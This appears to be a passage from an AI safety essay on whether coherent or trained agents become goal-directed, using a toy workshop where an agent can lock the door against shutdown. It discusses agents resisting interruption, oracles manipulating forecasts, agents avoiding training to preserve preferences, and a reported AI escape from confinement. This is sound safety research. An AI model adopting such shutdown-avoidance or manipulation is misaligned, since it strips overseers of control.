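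Heath trained one simple classifier to recognise intended behaviour and another to recognise cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The resulting agent never cheated but mostly failed to do anything, and he points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most experiments only once. So it is still unclear whether learned approval would make agents safe and useful, or whether the cheating would return with longer training.

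### Copying an expert within limits

A designer with no good overseer might instead have the agent copy a capable one. A proposal from May 2026 starts with a trading agent that cares only about profit. A second agent scores 1 for doing what the trader would do in its place, if that is legal, and 1 for making no trade if it isn't. The second agent's preferences are about its acts, but it can trade as well as the agent it copies, except when that agent would break the law.

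The exception can greatly reduce how much the copy produces. Suppose the model in the workshop is the agent that values parts, and locking the door is illegal. The model would lock the door whenever at least six steps remain, so the copy waits at each of those steps. It starts work when five steps are left, if nobody has switched it off by then, and makes 2.4 parts on average. In a hundred-step job it waits 95 times and makes practically nothing. Abstaining works well when illegal acts are rare and separate from the rest of the plan, as they may be in trading, but badly when the model's whole plan begins with an illegal act.

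A better model would look for the best legal plan, which in the workshop is to work throughout. But that requires building a far-sighted agent that respects the rule, which was the original problem. The copy must also judge one act at a time, because if it adds up its rewards, it gains by locking the door once and then copying the model undisturbed.

The proposal estimates very roughly that training a model and then a copy of it would double the cost. It concedes that the model might be dangerous before anyone has copied it. It also notes that acts are often harder to judge than results. For example, a trader learns its profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

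### When a forecast changes what it predicts

People could also use AI only to answer questions and take all the actions themselves. Such a system, called an oracle, still influences the world, because people act on its answers.

Suppose the workshop's owner asks an oracle every morning how many parts the machine will make, and cancels the job if the forecast is below three. The machine works throughout, so it makes 6.51 parts a day on average, but the number varies a lot. If the oracle's penalty is the square of its error, an honest forecast of 6.51 gives an average penalty of 11.6. If it forecasts zero, the owner cancels the job, the machine makes nothing, and the penalty is zero. An oracle that cares only about accuracy will therefore forecast zero every morning, which stops production.

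*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. For example, a device might hide the forecast on one randomly chosen morning in a hundred. On those mornings the job goes ahead and the oracle is scored. On the others the owner reads the forecast and the oracle gets no score. The oracle can't gain by forecasting zero, because the owner never sees a forecast that is scored, so its best answer is 6.51. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual state of the world, because that state no longer affects its reward.

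The design also helps with warnings. Suppose an oracle is scored on what happens after the owner reads its answer. If it forecasts a theft, she hires a guard and there is no theft. If it forecasts no theft, she hires no guard and the theft happens, so the oracle is wrong either way. A counterfactual oracle forecasts the theft that would happen without a warning, which is what she needs to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about risks. It also describes a version in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the oracle uses to plan, so people can read all the real ones.

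The oracle must maximize its score on the present question only. If it maximizes its total score over many mornings, it could use a forecast that the owner reads today to make tomorrow's output easier to predict. The owner also has to choose her question carefully, because a forecast for a world where nobody reads it doesn't show what will happen if she follows its advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information an answer can carry. A yes or no gives the oracle far less room to manipulate or help the owner than a page of prose does.

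### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to build a much more general predictor, which they call Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, it can answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the rest of the world, much like a counterfactual oracle. They expect it to help scientists form hypotheses and choose experiments, help people build more capable systems safely, and act as a guardrail for AI agents.

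As a guardrail, the predictor estimates the probability that an agent's proposed act will cause harm, and a separate rule blocks the act if that probability is too high. Suppose the agent in the workshop values parts and proposes locking the door. The predictor predicts that this will certainly keep people out, so the rule blocks it, and the agent takes its next best option, which is to work. But the agent still values parts, so it will look for other ways to keep people out. If somebody asked the predictor only about locks, the agent could still keep people out by standing against the door.

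*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026), whose authors include Bengio, develops the safety argument. The predictor learns from statements labelled with their epistemic context, roughly who claims what and on what grounds. It is trained to give the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign given those statements, and its reward never depends on what happens after people use a prediction. If the system needs to act, engineers add that ability in a separate program with guardrails.

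The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind its guardrails, under assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are to begin with. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose it had to be too optimistic on twenty questions, with a one-in-two chance of this on each. The probability of all twenty errors would be about one in a million if they were independent, but could be as high as one in two if they all came from one mistaken belief. The result therefore relies heavily on the assumption that coordinated errors are rare. It also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, and the paper acknowledges that people can still use an honest predictor as a component of a dangerous agent.

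### Can advice be enough?

Kosoy accepted that coherence doesn't imply goals, but she is much less willing to do without them. She thinks people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other people's dangerous AI. That would take sophisticated long-term plans in the physical world, and she considers the ability to produce such plans goal-directed almost by definition. She also doubts that planning can be split into a hard part for the machine and an easy part for the user.

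Shah agrees that useful AI must find acts that are good because of their long-term consequences, but he maintains, as he did about route planners, that the system needn't carry them out. Kosoy objects that people who follow a plan they can't understand are acting for the machine. This is half of a dilemma, because people who can understand the plan might as well let the machine carry it out once they have checked it.

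The first half of the dilemma is hard to escape. Christiano describes an AI that proposes an unusual design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can build it and hope, or refuse and give up every good idea of that kind. The second half is weaker, because a machine that carries out an approved plan needn't care about the plan's purpose. If a planner returns "lock the door, then work", the owner can ask for the best plan that leaves the door unlocked and give that to a machine that only follows instructions. That machine will make 6.51 parts and won't look for a better plan. If something happens that the plan doesn't cover, the machine has to stop and ask, or somebody has to let it plan.

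Kosoy expects systems that learn to plan by imitating people, or by predicting what people would say, to lose to systems that plan for themselves. Forecasting is difficult when you don't know in advance which features of the future matter, and a cautious system has to hold back whenever it isn't confident. She thinks the imitators would come too late if an AI could gain a decisive advantage before any AI could imitate a person accurately for long periods and faster than real time. Even if accurate imitation came first, a goal-directed system released before a defence was ready would probably still win. Shah replies that his view doesn't depend on imitating people, since route planners don't do that.

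Shah and Kosoy are partly answering different questions. Shah's examples show that a system can do useful planning without pursuing anything. Kosoy's argument is about whether such systems would do well enough against opponents without their limits, and the example of a route planner doesn't answer that. In a hundred-step contest between workshops, the owner who leaves the door unlocked makes a tenth as many parts as the one who locks it. This shortfall matters a great deal if the parts are weapons, but hardly at all if she needs only ten parts.

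### Caring about outcomes and other things

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a compromise in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. His agent plans far ahead, but scores each plan on both whether there will be lots of paperclips in the end and whether humans will remain in control. It then picks a plan that does well on both. The second criterion applies throughout the plan, because if it applied only to the end, the agent could take over now and hand power back later.

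An agent like this has two advantages over one that judges single acts. It can invent things its overseer would never have thought of, and it has a reason not to turn itself into an agent that ignores human control, because a plan to do so would score badly on the second question. Byrnes admits that it will make fewer paperclips than an agent that cares only about paperclips, but points out that people care about more than outcomes and still invented rocket engines.

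A commenter complained that this was too abstract and asked for the mathematics in a toy environment. The workshop can serve as one. Suppose a plan's score is the expected number of parts plus a fixed bonus for human control. As the job gets longer, the agent can gain more parts by locking people out, so the bonus outweighs that gain by less and less. If the agent instead gets a bonus worth one part for every step at which people can get in, it leaves the door unlocked however long the job is.

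Byrnes also allows for more complicated ways of combining the scores. For example, the agent could reject any plan with more than a 1% chance of shutting people out, then choose the remaining plan that yields the most parts. This works for a job of any length, but the agent will shut people out with a probability of exactly 1%. The agent isn't coherent either, because its preferences violate continuity. A plan just inside the limit can be its favourite while one just outside is unacceptable.

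All of these versions assume that the agent has the right concept of human control. An agent with that concept won't lock the door or stand against it, so nobody has to list every way of keeping people out. Byrnes calls it a hard, open question how an AI would learn such a concept and what it would do in strange situations where the concept breaks down.

### Where the planning goes

An agent that ignores outcomes can do useful work only if its acts suit the situation, so something else has to supply the foresight. The table shows where that foresight comes from in several workshop designs and what the owner gets from each.

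| Design | Who works out the consequences | Parts, ten steps | Parts, a hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent values parts | The agent | 9 | 99 |
| An overseer always rates working highest | Whoever decided that working is best | 6.51 | 10 |
| An overseer rates acts by the parts she expects | The overseer | 9 | 99 |
| The agent copies a parts-maximiser but waits instead of locking | The parts-maximiser | 2.4 | Almost none |
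| A planner proposes, and the owner rules out locking | The planner and the owner | 6.51 | 10 |

Moving the planning elsewhere is worthwhile if people can inspect it there or trust whoever does it. An overseer can explain why she rated an act highly, and an owner can read a plan before using it. But for every design in the table, the only way to make more parts in this workshop than by working throughout is to have the door locked.

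A learned model of the overseer can also reintroduce the goal. Christiano describes Yudkowsky's worry that a system trained to predict what people approve of might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and get the quantity slightly wrong. Suppose the workshop's overseer has rated thousands of acts and always put working first, but locking the door has never come up. Her ratings fit equally well with the theory that she likes to see the agent work and the theory that she likes whatever leads to the most parts. An agent that adopts the second theory predicts a high rating for locking the door and locks it, even though it considers only its present act. The designer can rule out that theory by asking her about the door, but only if the designer thinks to ask.

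## Whether training would preserve passive preferences

A designer who has chosen the right preferences still has to get them into a machine. Modern AI systems get any preferences they have from training, which strengthens whatever scores well. Shah showed that a coherent agent can twitch for ever or follow a random table. This leaves open whether training would produce such an agent, and whether one that could change itself would stay that way.

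### Does fixing inconsistencies create goals?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people read too much into Shah's result. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function. But she argues that coherence can still affect what behaviour to expect, because it can make some kinds more likely than others without making any impossible.

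Her argument depends on the difference between looking coherent and being coherent. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's plan. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle their argument. An agent may likewise stay still because it prefers to or because its preferences are deadlocked, and only the first kind of stillness is likely to last.

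Another of her examples is a shopping assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Suppose it is driven by a liking for gyms, better gyms and money, each of which counts for more in some comparisons than in others, rather than by a desire for that exact sequence of purchases. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers have the same reason to change it, and a rival without the fault has an advantage over it.

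Grace guesses that such repairs usually leave an agent close to where it started. If it will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to end up wanting something unrelated, such as a ride on a dolphin. Before the repair, the agent wastes effort undoing its own work, like a company run in turn by three chief executives with different plans. Afterwards it pursues roughly its old aims more effectively. She thinks few agents would repair themselves into twitching robots or into indifference to everything.

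This affects some passive agents more than others. An agent that consistently ranks waiting first has no inconsistency to repair. Grace agrees that an agent which values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no reason of its own to change, provided it really does value Tuesday's balls more. Its owner may still want to change it if she would pay at most $13 for a ball and it buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The agents at risk of losing their passivity are those that are passive because of a conflict, like the committee whose members stopped vetoing each other once they could make a deal.

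Even those agents can become consistent without locking the door. Suppose the workshop agent values parts and sometimes acts as if an unlocked door were worth two parts, sometimes three. In a ten-step job, locking the door gains it 2.49 parts. If it settles on a single figure, and every figure between two and three is equally likely, it has about an even chance of never locking the door in jobs of that length. In a twenty-step job, locking gains 10.2 parts, so it locks the door whichever figure it picks. It does so because it values parts and the job is long, and becoming consistent only makes it choose the same way each time.

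Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't made people consistent about gambles, though she notes that engineers have built machines that quickly did what took evolution ages. A commenter added that consistency may take a lot of resources and that a simple patch will often be enough. For example, the shopping assistant could adopt a rule against taking discounts on anything it has just upgraded, and keep its other inconsistencies.

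### What it takes to have a preference

Ngo replied under Grace's essay that her argument relies on a notion of preferences that nobody has defined. If preferences are just patterns in behaviour, Shah's construction applies and every agent is already coherent. If they are something inside the agent, somebody has to explain what that something is. Grace suggests that a preference tends to produce acts that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances, but Ngo points out that this again defines preferences by behaviour.

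Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies on reaching zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a theorem showing that doctors should treat patients as if they had health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but said it would be a bad guide to building an artificial liver, because livers work through cells and tissues and contain no health points. He thinks people who design AI systems in terms of utilities are making the same mistake.

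Ngo is right that the theory doesn't explain what preferences are in a real machine, which makes it hard to predict how a particular system would repair itself. But Grace's rough definition is enough to exclude the twitching robot, which favours no outcome in any circumstances, so her argument doesn't apply to such a machine.

Shah replied that he accepted the argument if it started from an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but he denied that a system must care about things just because it is superintelligent. He could imagine a superintelligent expert system that didn't, and he thought it questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

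Grace then distinguished weak goals, where outcomes sometimes influence what the agent does, from strong goals, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She thought coherence pushes agents from weak goals towards strong ones. Shah agreed that this made sense but didn't know how strong the effect was. He said current arguments were weaker at the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. Grace thought the pressure towards strong goals probably disappears for an agent with no goals at all. Neither knew whether the pressure is strong as soon as an agent has a slight goal, or only when the agent is already close to being a full maximiser.

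It is unclear what would happen to an agent that is only nearly passive. It slightly prefers having parts, and whether that preference grows into a policy of locking the door depends on its margin and its other values. Coherence gives it a reason to act consistently on its preferences, including its preference for waiting.

### Training that grades results

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Shah's essay in 2026 that it had missed how the argument works in practice. Almost any reinforcement learning bases reward on what happens later, and an agent that runs around in circles gets less of it. Training would therefore eliminate a preference for histories full of circles, even though one can always invent such a preference. He thinks this is also why most animals behave, in daily life, as if they had ranked desires.

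The workshop example suggests that this argument extends beyond circles. If training grades an agent by how many parts it has made after ten steps, the agent loses one part by starting with a walk round the bench and 2.49 by leaving the door unlocked. Training strong enough to remove the walk would therefore remove the builder's favourite habit, leaving the door unlocked, even faster.

In a reply apparently written by Steven Byrnes, he accepts most of this but says that the argument needs two premises. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist shutdown. Shah's point was that the argument can't do without the first premise, since an agent might, for instance, want to avoid all planning and act at random. Training may well support that premise, particularly when developers reward a model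 for a final result that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Byrnes strongly expects future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem rules out the alternative, and he thinks this leaves an important opportunity for people trying to make AI safe.

Part of the dispute was about what "coherence arguments" means. One commenter insisted that the term had always covered a wide range of reasoning, including Yudkowsky's about training. Byrnes answered that a forecast of how developers will train their systems is a different sort of claim from a theorem about consistent preferences. Shah had earlier said he might change his title to say that coherence arguments don't imply AI risk. However the term is used, an opponent of passivity still has to show that training will make agents care about outcomes.

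Byrnes illustrated the missing premise with a class of teenagers in a pretend stock market. They don't care about ending up with money and only want the prices to show their favourite joke numbers. Anyone who did want money could make easy profits. The other commenter replied that the jokers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade consistently. That is right if money decides who keeps playing. But developers choose how a training run is graded, and it works like such a market only to the extent that the grades reward results.

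Yudkowsky also cited a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI systems hacked their way out of confinement. He took it as a sign that training produces systems organised enough to break out, rather than systems with odd preferences about each local decision.

The incident is good evidence that agents trained by current methods can organise their actions well enough to escape. Such agents are clearly not passive in that setting. The incident is much weaker evidence about what they prefer. An agent that wants something outside has a reason to break out, but an agent that has only learned to get past every obstacle would break out too. The incident also doesn't show what would happen to an agent trained to be passive.

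### What training would select in the workshop

A crude model of training shows how fast selection can work. It starts with 99 agents that work throughout and one that locks the door first. Each round replaces every agent with copies in proportion to the average number of parts it makes, keeping the total at 100.

| Steps in each job | Parts, working throughout | Parts, locking first | Rounds until about half the agents lock |
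|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.10 | 4 | Never |
| 10 | 6.51 | 9 | 14 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 19 | 6 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 99 | 2 |

An agent that only waits scores zero and disappears after one round, however long the job is. So training that rewards parts can't preserve strict passivity, though it could preserve the partial kind the builder wants, where the agent works but leaves the door alone.

The builder can change the grades to penalise locking. If she deducts three parts for it, an agent that locks first scores 6 in a ten-step job, and selection favours agents that work throughout. In a twenty-step job with the same penalty, the agent that locks first scores 16, against 8.78 for one that works throughout, so selection favours locking again. Grading each act separately, as MONA does, avoids this problem provided the overseer rates working above locking. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against passive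 preferences that lower the agent's score, but it doesn't apply to those that leave the score unchanged or raise it.

Selection also acts on what agents do in training, and agents with different preferences can do the same things. In five-step jobs, an agent that values parts and an agent that only prefers to work at each step both leave the door alone. Both average 4.10 parts, so training on such jobs can't favour either. In a ten-step job, the agent that values parts locks the door. A builder who trained an agent only on five-step jobs would see it behave well throughout and still not know which of the two she had.

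Training that rewards an outcome needn't produce an agent that values that outcome. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things, such as food, sex and friendship. It is therefore uncertain whether training would instil either a love of parts or a love of leaving doors unlocked.

Training might even select for gaining resources in a system that has no preference about them. One commenter on Shah's essay described how this could happen to a chess program that learns which moves to examine. Examining many positions early in a game uses up the computer's memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs to free some, which lets the chess program search further and win more often. Training would reinforce this early searching, although the program has no representation of other programs. The case is hypothetical, but the commenter compared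 it to a real one, in which an evolved tic-tac-toe program learned to request a board so large that its opponents crashed. Another commenter pointed out that a memory limit would prevent the chess case, and that a programmer is more likely to think of this by looking at the code than by studying theorems about maximisers.

Selection also can't favour locking the door if none of the hundred agents ever locks it. A capable agent might use this to protect its preferences, just as a person who knows that a drug is addictive can refuse to try it and so avoid the experience that would change what they want. A workshop agent that values an unbroken run of waits, and foresees that making parts would train it to value parts, has a reason never to make one. But the builder would probably delete a machine that makes nothing. An agent that works and values an unlocked door is better placed, because it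 earns decent grades while avoiding the one act that would change it. It would keep that preference only if training didn't make it try unusual acts at random, and many training methods do.

The damage from a slightly wrong preference depends on what sort of preference it is. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* considers a function that gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest. Suppose it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. This error would not be catastrophic. Shah thinks the usual fear of slightly wrong utility functions concerns errors about a broad concept, such as whether people care about their experiences being real. Training could easily produce these broader errors, because a system that learns from examples has to extend them to new cases by some general rule.

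Older arguments often skipped the question of what training produces. A comment on *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* reconstructs one of them. People tried to think of goals that wouldn't lead a superintelligent AI to seek power, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else. Each attempt failed on closer inspection, so they concluded that the vast majority of possible goals lead to disaster. The commenter thinks that later work on impact measures, limited goals and quantilisers has made safe goals look less impossible. Even if the older conclusion were right, we couldn't infer from it how likely training is to produce a dangerous goal, because training doesn't pick from the possible goals at random.

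### Why developers might want agents with goals

Developers may also give systems goals on purpose. In a follow-up essay in January 2019, Shah wrote that people have goals and want powerful AI systems to help achieve them, so they would naturally build systems that pursue goals too. He regards this as quite different from an argument that any superintelligent system must have goals. If the goals come from what developers want rather than from intelligence itself, somebody could design other systems that do the same jobs, or persuade researchers not to build the dangerous kind.

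The workshop's owner has this incentive. She wants parts, and over a hundred steps an agent that pursues parts makes ten times as many as one that leaves the door alone. But if she may later change her mind, she loses by being locked out, so her own goals also give her a reason to prefer an agent she can interrupt.

Shah described an assistant that pursues a goal because he has it, and switches goals when he does. He finds such an assistant distinctly less goal-directed, and thinks it wouldn't have all the usual instrumental reasons to gain power and protect itself. If his assistant ran the workshop, it would need to hear from him when he had enough parts, so it would have a reason to keep the door unlocked. Much depends on whether training produces an assistant that follows his current wishes or one that has adopted the first goal he gave it.

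When he wrote the essay, he doubted that simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, would lead to general AI. He later gave it more of a chance, and so thought powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed. He considered it likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, that deep reinforcement learning would produce strongly goal-directed systems. This is a significant concession, but it is consistent with his argument that coherence doesn't require goals, because it is based on how people train systems rather than on the axioms.

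Kosoy adds that a system may develop goals even if nobody designed it to, for instance if training finds a program that itself searches for ways to achieve something. Choosing a suitable design may therefore not be enough to avoid goals, since the designer would also have to check what program training had produced. Another participant in these debates told Shah that he saw a bigger risk in people's incentives to build goal-directed agents than in any tendency of intelligent systems to become rational maximisers on their own.

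Competition could put further pressure on short-sighted agents. The same discussion describes a patient rival who offers people whatever they want for now in return for everything after the year 2200. Someone who acts as if only the near future matters would accept. Likewise, the workshop agent that looks only five steps ahead would give up the output of the last ninety-five steps of a hundred-step job for one extra part today. It breaks no axiom, and it gains according to its preferences at that moment. But over many such bargains, far-sighted agents would end up with most of the resources. An owner could guard against this by not letting the agent make such bargains, or by making them herself.

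### How consistent current models are

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examines whether large language models have coherent values or merely repeat opinions from their training data. It has a model choose between options in many scenarios, then tests whether a single utility function fits the choices and whether the model ranks gambles by their expected utility. The paper reports that more capable models have more coherent stated preferences. It concludes from this that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer AI systems as they gain autonomy, and it proposes studying and changing their utilities directly.

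If Grace's argument is right, we would expect a trend towards consistency, but the trend could have other explanations. A more capable model may give a more consistent summary of what people say they value, and it may misread fewer questions. Both could happen without the model noticing a conflict in its preferences and repairing it.

Coherence in such a survey also doesn't show whether a model is passive. A model that always preferred an empty bench to a full one would be perfectly consistent. Another might always say that nine parts are better than six, yet never think of locking the door when put to work in the workshop. The survey measures how a model ranks outcomes described to it, not whether it would act to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

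Indifference is particularly easy to misread. Suppose a model is indifferent between three outcomes and answers each of the three possible comparisons at random. Two of the eight equally likely sets of answers form a cycle, so researchers who treat every answer as a strict preference will find the model inconsistent a quarter of the time, although its preferences satisfy all four axioms. They can correct for this by repeating each question and treating an even split as indifference. If they don't, a model that goes from indifference to strict preferences will appear to have become more rational.

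Researchers could look for passivity by describing a default, offering the model larger and larger gains for departing from it, and recording where it switches. An agent that gets 100 for an unbroken run of waits and 1 for each part should refuse nine parts and accept 101, while one that is indifferent to waiting should accept the first part. Researchers would then have to put the model in a situation where it could depart from the default. They would also have to vary the length of the job, because an agent that refuses nine parts in a ten-step job may accept the larger number it could get in 200 steps.
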